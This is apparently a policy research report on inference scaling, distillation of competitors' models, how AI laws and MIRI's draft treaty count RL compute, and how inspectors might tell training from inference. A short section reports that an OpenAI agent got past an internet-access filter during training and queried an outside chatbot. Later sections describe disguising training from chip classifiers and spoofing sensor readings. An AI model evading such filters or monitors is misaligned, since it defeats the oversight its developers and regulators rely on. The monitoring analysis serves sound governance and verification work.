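effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute on a question. Those four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP. Laws that count only training compute would not account for this gain.

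Whether this is practical depends mostly on the number of questions. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10,000 times the compute of a 1,000-token answer is 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one six-millionth of the compute needed to pretrain the model on 20 trillion tokens. But a billion such answers would take more than 160 times the pretraining compute. A company or government could therefore get exceptional performance on a few important tasks long before it could offer the same to the public.

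Ord expects several consequences if companies spend most of their extra compute on answering questions:

- A company could run fewer copies of each new model. If each task takes a hundred times more inference, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks.
- The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. Researchers could then study them, and show them to political leaders, before they changed the economy.
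- Stolen or openly published weights would be less valuable, because whoever obtained them would still have to pay for the inference.
- Customers with more money would get better answers.
- Companies would need fewer enormous single-site data centers. Governments would find it harder to keep track of frontier models by watching the largest sites, and would lose some of the leverage they get from approving power plants.

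If these predictions are right, control over serving chips would matter more, and control over pretraining clusters would matter less.

In the second case, companies use the expensive inference to produce better training data. That could revive pretraining, if the main obstacle has been a shortage of good text. Or a developer could improve a model repeatedly by training it on its own best work. The resulting model might be much more capable without costing more to run, and the company could secretly use it in-house for some time. Ord worries that officials wouldn't know how good the best systems were, and that very powerful AI might arrive sooner. He therefore favours rules that make companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

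The two cases can occur together, and Ord expected both. Inference already uses most of the chips in an RL run such as Beam's, and customers pay for longer reasoning from finished models.

### How far more inference can replace training

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replied to Ord in detail in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which compares published scores from many models. He found that scores rose more and more slowly as models used more tokens, and that past some point more tokens didn't help. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. He concludes that a model can gain only so much from inference before it needs more training. He wrote the paper as a fellow working with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence,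 but his conclusions aren't necessarily MIRI's.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. That nearly matches Ord's rule, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7. They disagree about how much training inference can replace. Ord's example needs four orders of magnitude of extra inference, and Ruiloba Portilla thinks a model would stop improving before then. Ord had acknowledged that many methods reach such a plateau, but he expected developers to keep finding better ones. He pointed to a test in which OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

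The evidence for the 1.4 figure is fairly weak. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be 25 times as many. These figures also count tokens rather than computation, and a smaller model needs less computation per token. If the models with less training had a third as many active parameters, 14 times the tokens would take only about five times the FLOP. Substituting extra inference for training may therefore take less computation than either estimate suggests, at least until the model stops improving.

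The GPQA comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates. A cleaner comparison uses two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla tested both at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with the weights fixed. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. These gains per token are rough estimates from only three settings per model, but like the Erdős results, they suggest that training matters most on hard problems.

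On most of the benchmarks, newer models could also use more tokens before their scores stopped rising, but their gain per token showed no consistent change.

### The falling price of an old frontier

In a reply to a related argument by Ord, Epoch AI accepts that difficult tasks need a lot of inference at first but doubts that they stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini on high effort needed 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 on low effort needed about 5 million. Each token cost more with the newer model, so the total cost fell about threefold, or about fivefold per year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. If costs fell tenfold per year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

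Ruiloba Portilla gets a much faster decline. He calculated the cost of reaching various scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and found that it fell by a median factor of 73 per year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave factors of 27 and 32,000. Epoch AI itself once estimated that the price of tokens at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 per year, but it now warns that such figures are unusually vulnerable to companies training for the benchmarks. It also notes that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. The slower estimate therefore seems safer, though it still implies a very fast decline.

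If prices fall this quickly, whoever pays for expensive inference gains only a temporary lead. Even if a state controlled who could reach the frontier today, many companies might be able to afford the same performance within two years. But much of the fall in prices comes from new models, including small ones that learn from larger ones, as well as from better chips and software. Blocking all further training would therefore slow the fall. Controlling only the largest pretraining clusters would slow it much less, because training a small model doesn't require one.

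### Turning expensive answers into weights

Distillation can let a developer do the extra computation behind good answers once instead of repeating it for every problem. The developer runs a model with extra compute, perhaps making a hundred attempts at each problem, and keeps the answers that pass a check. It then fine-tunes the model on those answers, which makes similar ones more likely on the first attempt. If this raised the success rate on such problems from 2 to 20 percent, nine attempts would give the same 87 percent chance of at least one success that previously took a hundred. The attempts can run on a serving fleet, and only the fine-tuning needs a trainer. RL is similar, though it usually learns from the failed attempts as well.

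A developer can use more inference compute to improve a model's answers (amplification), train the model to give those answers directly (distillation), and then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. Its neural network looked at a position and estimated which moves a strong player would choose and who would win. The program chose each move by using the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which gave better moves than the network's first guess. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search and the winners of the games. A search with the improved network then found even better moves.

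Within three days, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. With search, it was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Distillation had therefore put a great deal of skill into the weights, but the program was superhuman only when it also used search during the game.

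Go is an unusually favourable case because the rules always settle who has won. Language models have similarly clear feedback in parts of mathematics and programming, but not in most other work. Ord thinks the same cycle might work for language models, but says it could fail by levelling off quickly, taking too long at each step, or requiring a much larger model each time.

Ruiloba Portilla finds only indirect evidence that companies are doing this. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than would be ideal if only training cost mattered, which makes the models cheaper to run. Relative to that ideal, model size has been halving about every 15 months. Cheaper inference helps companies produce large amounts of training data, but it also lowers the cost of serving customers, so the trend doesn't show which purpose they had in mind.

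### Learning from a competitor's answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's capability without access to its weights by sending questions through the ordinary paid service, saving the answers and fine-tuning its own model on them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, the quality of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much compute it has for training. The original developer's safety measures may not carry over to the copy.

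The training itself can be quite small. Suppose a company collects 16 million answers averaging 5,000 tokens, or 80 billion tokens in all. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take:

6 × 100 billion × 80 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is 0.4 percent of the compute for pretraining the same model on 20 trillion tokens. Distillation doesn't make pretraining unnecessary, because the copier still needs a good base model. But even if a state owned the pretraining clusters and the weights, others could copy some of a model's capability through the service that sells its answers.

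A competitor can also get a model's answers indirectly, by buying other people's conversations with it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct collection. The model's developer may see only normal customers doing normal work.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude in this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Just Security, some of DeepSeek's requests effectively had Claude score answers for RL, so a served model can supply another company with rewards as well as training examples. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese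 AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic later made larger claims about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops Qwen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic told two American senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. Either the traffic grew sharply over the summer or Anthropic had linked more accounts to the company. The same publication attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in those three months and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It also says both companies secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

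Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, and it gives account numbers, dates and descriptions of the traffic. It can see what its own service received, but it has less direct evidence of who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. Outsiders can't check its records. Anthropic also says that in its own research, a smaller number of exchanges produced significant improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning, but it doesn't say how large those improvements were.

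The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been the most public. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and American officials said the models it had copied included Anthropic's Fable 5. The journalist Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI experts objected to the lack of evidence and pointed out that a model's output isn't protected by copyright. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Fable 5 had become public only two weeks before Kimi K3, and joked that his company must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". This is a good reply about Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out copying from older Claude models. In its September account, which mostly concerns its Opus models, Anthropic says Moonshot began collecting answers in May.

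On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked a core group of them to Moonshot. It wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one operation, and it said that nobody had broken into its systems. The campaign allegedly began on July 1 and intensified later that month, with up to 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, so only the earlier, apparently smaller part of the campaign could have contributed to that model.

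On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA similarly accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Distillation is common, and Anthropic itself notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

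In October, The Information, citing anonymous sources, claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, nobody had published technical evidence, and neither the two companies nor OpenAI had confirmed the claim. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. The sources said the Chinese companies had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its defences. Anthropic says this reduced the data that copiers could collect by around 90 to 99 percent. If the sources and Anthropic are both right, a developer can make copying much harder, but copiers may move to whichever frontier model has the weakest protection.

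## How do laws and treaty drafts count reinforcement learning and inference?

The main AI laws treat RL as training and exclude the computation used to answer customers. The laws are less clear about rollouts, which are both inference and part of training. The European Commission's instructions are the most detailed, and they probably require a developer to count every rollout, including those it discards. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate limit on post-training, but it would also put nearly every sizeable group of AI chips under monitoring, including chips that only serve customers.

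### Rules about models and rules about sites

A law can impose duties based on a model or a site. Under a model rule, a developer has duties once the computation used to make a model exceeds a set amount. Under a site rule, an owner has duties once a building contains enough hardware, regardless of how that hardware has been used.

Spreading a run across several sites affects site rules much more than model rules. Suppose a law covers any site with at least 10,000 AI chips. A company could put 2,000 chips for training at one site and 2,000 for rollouts at each of four others, and the law would cover none of them. The split wouldn't affect a model rule, because the run's total FLOP is the same wherever the chips are. The site rule in the revoked US Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical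 capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Model rules have a different weakness. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but the total for a model comes from the developer's own records, and it depends heavily on what the developer has to include. For example, suppose a company pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. During RL, the model then writes 20 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the company trains on a tenth of them:

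- pretraining: 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- training on 2 trillion tokens of rollouts: 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- generating those 2 trillion tokens: 0.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- generating the 18 trillion discarded tokens: 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only weight updates count, 7.6 × 10²⁴ if the rollouts used for training also count, and 11.2 × 10²⁴ if discarded rollouts count too. Only the last figure exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

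### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. RL clearly counts as training, since Recital 97 of the Act names it as a typical training method (quoted in Open Future, 2025).

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers calculating the total should generally include all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that isn't public, they should include the computation used to generate it, even for data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100.

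The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but a rollout is text that a model generates and a developer uses for training, so the passage on synthetic data seems to cover it. A developer might object that the passage covers only data sets made in advance, but the general rule leads to the same answer.

Under the guidelines, developers needn't count the computation used to evaluate a model, train a separate reward model, or recompute intermediate results to save memory. They can also leave out failed data-generation experiments if they discard the results. This exception seems to cover rollouts from an abandoned trial but not rollouts discarded during the main run. The guidelines don't address the computation used to run a judge model that scores rollouts, though it seems to count under the general rule.

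Because the Act counts FLOP, RL makes up a smaller share of the total than it does of chip time. Reflection's Beam, whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would stay under the EU's threshold even if RL had taken the same amount. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold.

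Ordinary inference for customers doesn't count toward the total, because Recital 111 of the Act refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", and answering a question doesn't improve the model. Training after release does count. The Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, and expects the developer to keep track of the total throughout. Cursor's real-time RL combines inference and training by updating the model on customers' sessions. The weight updates should count, but it is unclear whether the sessions do, since Cursor would have run that computation anyway to serve its customers.

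The rules are also fairly lenient on distillation. A company that trains on another model's private answers should count the computation used to generate them, but not the computation used to train that model. In the earlier example of 16 million copied answers, fine-tuning took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the copied model also had 100 billion active parameters, generating the answers would add 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. The total is less than 1 percent of the threshold.

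A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original figure is unavailable, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)). Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. But Cursor's later training for Composer 2 apparently used about three times as much compute as the training of the base model it started from, so if that figure refers to FLOP, Cursor was well over the limit.

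The European Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the 10²⁵ line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the line can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

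### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. It would be odd to read "computing power for reinforcement learning" as excluding rollouts, which are most of what the chips in an RL run produce. The definition doesn't mention discarded rollouts, but they probably count too, since they also use computing power for RL. The definition doesn't cover inference for customers.

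New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, plus a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. Only the final training run counted toward that cost, not experiments, and the bill did not specifically mention rollouts. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The copying example above would cost about $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and a quarter of peak speed, so it would have fallen below that threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's. If the amended definition of training compute follows California's wording, New York's law also explicitly counts RL.

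### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that would stop large-scale training while letting people go on using existing models. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and names RL and self-play as examples. There are three limits:

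- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned.
- Post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP would be banned, including any further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data and would allow only listed techniques.

Scher and colleagues set the limit lower for post-training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so a treaty couldn't stop people from running them, but it could stop anyone from improving them much.

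The post-training limit would rule out RL at anything near its current scale. At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters could generate and train on 125 billion tokens, or 2.5 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens. Beam's run produced more than 80 million rollouts. If the limit covered only the trainer's work, the allowance would rise by a third, to 167 billion tokens. The draft doesn't specify whether generating rollouts counts towards the limit, though it seems to be part of the process that optimises the model.

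| Rule | Do rollouts count? | Do discarded rollouts count? | Does inference for customers count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | probably, as synthetic data | probably, except from failed experiments | no; open if the sessions are used for training |
| California's SB 53 | probably, as part of RL | not stated, but probably | no |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | not stated | not stated | no |
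| MIRI's draft treaty | probably, as part of RL | not stated | no |

The bigger gap in the draft is data that a developer generates separately. Suppose a company uses an existing model to make 100 attempts at each of many problems, keeps the best answers, and fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on those answers, which total 167 billion tokens. The fine-tuning takes 10²³ FLOP, which is just within the limit. Generating all the attempts with a model of the same size takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it changes no weights, so the draft appears to permit it as inference. Under the EU's guidelines, all of that compute would count. However, the inspectors would see the training data and could refuse the fine-tuning run.

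The draft's limits also apply to each run separately, and Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so a developer could try to divide one long RL run into many small ones. The draft's restrictions on AI research would give the authorities another ground for stopping this, but a cumulative total like the EU's would be simpler.

The treaty also has a very broad site rule. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues anticipated that developers might spread out their chips, so their definition of a cluster covers chips in one place, chips connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". The last category would probably include the clusters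 that produced Cursor's rollouts, even though they exchanged weights with the trainer only through cloud storage.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because a cluster that small can't do much training. They calculate that at half of peak speed, the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, it would reach the post-training limit in 73 days, but RL is much less efficient. Beam's run probably achieved at most about 6 percent of peak speed, and at that rate the cluster would take 20 months to reach the limit.

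The treaty therefore has no separate category of training facility. A serving fleet would have to be declared because its chips could be used for training, and inspectors would have to check that they weren't. Whether inspectors can tell the difference is a separate technical problem. Large data centers could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running old models.

Scher and colleagues admit that their approach works only if it starts early enough. They write that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They also mention inference scaling as an early sign that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs.

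### Can a model stay under the line and still reach the frontier?

Ansari (2026) says in *Beyond Training* that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory code do not address inference. That is true of inference for customers, but the EU does count inference that produces training data. Ansari also suggests that extra inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

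In *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi argues that a developer could train a model below a legal threshold, give it a large inference budget and match frontier models without facing the stricter rules. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold, but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

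R1 shows that a model below the threshold can match a leading one. It is much weaker evidence that inference made up for less training, because o1, the model it matched, also reasons at inference time. DeepSeek may instead have trained its model more efficiently. A better test would hold the weights fixed and vary the inference compute, or compare models with different amounts of training at many levels of inference compute.

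Ruiloba Portilla did roughly the latter, and his results support only a limited version of the argument. At his exchange rate, the saving in Ansari's example would require about 630 times as much inference, and the plateaus he found make it doubtful that a model could use that much. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful, but whoever sets them should allow for what inference can add.

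His evidence also has gaps. He didn't study setups where a model makes repeated attempts and a checker picks the best one, which is where extra inference can help most. Most of his benchmarks cover science, maths and other work with checkable answers, and his training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an apparent plateau may come from a test's limit on time or steps rather than from the model. It adds that longer runs sometimes make a model perform worse, so removing those limits wouldn't always help.

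Caparelli Piochi cites another finding, that a smaller model with extended reasoning can outperform one fourteen times larger at standard settings. This finding matters for a law meant to cover everything above a fixed level of danger, because the smaller model may reach that level. It matters less for who controls the frontier, because whoever has the better-trained model can extend its reasoning too, and can usually stay ahead by using the same amount of inference compute.

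The paper also claims that the inference used by agents can far exceed a model's training budget, and mentions single tasks that involve hundreds of calls to the model. This can be true of all a model's tasks combined, but it is very unlikely for a single task. Even a task with a thousand calls of 50,000 tokens each, to a model with 100 billion active parameters, would take only 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/350,000 of the compute used to train R1.

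The EU can still regulate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can designate it based on its capabilities. But officials have to notice those capabilities first, and they may miss them if they test the model with too little inference. Caparelli Piochi's argument is stronger here. A safety test at one inference budget may reveal little about a model that customers later run at a much larger one. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved an additional open maths problem when a pricing error gave it nearly twice the intended budget.

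Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for each call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. All three seem feasible for models that customers reach through a developer's own service. But a limit per call doesn't restrict the number of calls, so someone could still make thousands of attempts and keep the best. Developers of open-weight models would only have to make disclosures, since they don't control how much inference others use. The proposal doesn't cover distillation.

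### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI set a different boundary in September 2026, after one of its agents had got past a filter on internet access during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would also pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

A pause that applied only to changes in a model's weights would have let the evaluations and the inference continue. But an agent with tools can get past a filter even when no one is training it. OpenAI chose which models to pause by capability and restricted inference by whether the model could use tools, so it didn't need to count FLOP or decide which of its buildings were training facilities. A government imposing the same pause would have to define "most capable" and "tool-use" clearly enough to enforce the definitions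 against a company that disputed them.

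## Can an inspector tell training from inference?

An inspector can probably tell ordinary training from inference by monitoring the chips or their power supply, although the evidence so far comes from small machines and simulations. RL is harder to identify, because a chip that produces rollouts is doing inference. To show that the chip is part of a training run, the inspector has to find out where its outputs go and whether updated weights come back. MIRI's draft treaty depends on inspectors being able to tell training from inference.

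### How training and serving differ physically

In pretraining, chips draw less power while they exchange gradients than while they calculate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second. Calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by roughly 30 percent during the rest.

Chips also work in steps when they serve customers, but requests arrive and finish at different times, so the mix of work changes at every step. Separate groups of chips also don't wait for each other. If the power use of a hundred groups rose and fell together, the total swing would be a hundred times that of one group, but when each group fluctuates independently, the rises and falls partly cancel and the total swing is only about ten times that of one group.

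Network traffic also differs between training and inference. Chips training a model exchange gradients, and often pieces of the weights, in the same order at every step, whereas separate groups of chips serving a model have little to exchange with each other.

A serving site's power draw tends to follow customer demand over a day, but a steady draw doesn't prove that a site is training. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated data centers using records of 98,000 computing jobs at MIT and 44 million requests to Microsoft's Azure. Sites that mixed queued jobs with serving often drew power more smoothly than sites that did only one, because the queued jobs used chips that customers had left idle. Rollouts can fill quiet hours in the same way, as they did on Cursor's serving chips. An inspector who saw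 level power overnight could conclude only that something was using the spare capacity.

### Reading the chips' own sensors

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether readings that NVIDIA chips already provide are enough to identify training. It uses nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is, each taken once a second. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model's weights or data. Rahman works at MIRI, whose proposed treaty would need this kind of monitoring.

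The researchers ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 that involved no machine learning, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining (a table in the paper lists 16 of these). Of the training workloads, 59 were attempts to disguise training as something else. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes of chip time each. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts the readings into categories, on some runs and tested it on others.

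Given 30 seconds of readings at a time, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. That error rate matters a great deal at a site that mostly serves customers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are training:

- training chips correctly flagged: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99
- other chips wrongly flagged: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

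Only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. An inspector could keep watching or demand stronger evidence before acting, but some non-training workloads may look like training every time. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore needs data on the pattern over time as well as a snapshot.

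The hardware was also far smaller than a frontier cluster. The study covered nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, but never more than eight chips in one server. The classifier worked well on chip models that it hadn't learned from. Rahman and Tajdari say that it also learned to recognise the traffic that passes between chips during training, but it must have relied on side effects, because none of the nine readings measures those links directly. They list no RL runs and acknowledge that they didn't test a server handling many users at once, so the study lacks the comparison most relevant to a commercial rollout fleet.

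*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which uses 24 more detailed measurements from a tool for debugging code on NVIDIA chips. Rahman and Tajdari report that it was 87 to 93 percent accurate but added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so an hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours. This is hardly practical for continuous monitoring, though an inspector might use it for short checks. The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because Wave distinguishes between families of inference rather than between inference and training. The tests used two gaming chips and the H100, according to the project's code page (sept-usc, *Wave*).

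Both approaches depend on authentic readings from the chip. A data center operator who can alter them can send the inspector readings from harmless work instead. Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that prevents this, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a second paper by Kimpson's team, says that the necessary protected sensors and software don't exist yet.

### A power meter outside the chips

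An inspector can own and seal a power meter on the cable that supplies a rack or a building, and so doesn't have to trust the operator's chips. But the meter measures only the total power used by many chips and jobs, so Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular cycle of training in that total.

The cycle doesn't keep perfect time, because one slow chip or a congested link can delay every step. Their detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from frame to frame, by finding the path with the highest score:

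V = (1 / N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here N is the number of frames and k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j. L is the logarithm of the ratio between the fluctuation's strength at that frequency and the typical strength in the frame, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty for moving to a neighbouring frequency. A move in a single frame is worthwhile only if the fluctuation at the new frequency is more than about 2.7 times as strong as at the current one. Training produces a strong line that the path can follow, while serving mostly produces scattered fluctuations.

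In the simulations, the detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without a large training run. A simpler test based on a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with a steady cycle but only 23 percent of those whose cycle drifted moderately. A fairly modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

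A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent error rate still means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

All the data center power readings in this study were simulated. The model of training power comes from earlier work that drew on published measurements, but its creators couldn't compare it closely with a real facility because the data are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against measured power. Their own measurements came from one A100 chip and from training small language models, mainly to find the overhead of hiding training. On that chip, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4 percent. They expect a much larger change in a cluster, where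 the chips wait for each other, but they haven't measured it.

Measurements taken closer to the chip provide better evidence. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a very fast probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Meters on racks and buildings would be much slower and would measure many chips at once.

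Even a reliable detector would only show that something has a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk inference, or a group of servers that only reads incoming prompts, might look like training. The detector also can't say how large a run is. The main obstacle, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* explains, is that the energy needed for one operation varies:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

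A power meter measures only total power use. In the worst case on A100 chips, its readings were consistent with more hidden work than the chip could have done in the whole period at its declared precision. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to about 6 percent of the chip's capacity. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to enforce a threshold in FLOP.

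The chip classifier and the power detector both missed more training when operators disguised it, but they still detected most of it in most tests.

### Rollout chips are correctly labelled as inference

When Beam's RL run was at its largest, 82 percent of its chips were running inference. An inspector with a perfect classifier who counted only the training chips would therefore have missed most of the hardware in the run.

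The problem is smaller when a developer uses the same chips for both jobs. With the timings in Gage's example of a synchronous run, shared chips would spend about 13 percent of their time training. Continuous monitoring should detect that, but a brief spot check could easily miss it.

When the rollout fleet is separate, the inspector needs evidence about the connection between the fleet and the trainer. Two identical groups of servers may both write code, one for customers and the other as rollouts. Only the second group sends its work to a trainer and gets new weights back. In Cursor's real-time RL, even watching the chip during a customer's session wouldn't show whether the session will be used for training, because Cursor can decide that afterwards.

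Sending updated weights back to the chips that generate answers is also specific to RL. If a company fine-tunes one model on another model's answers, the chips that generated those answers may never receive updated weights, and their only link to training is then where the company sent the answers.

### Finding the link to a trainer

Five sources of evidence could reveal this link, each with different costs:

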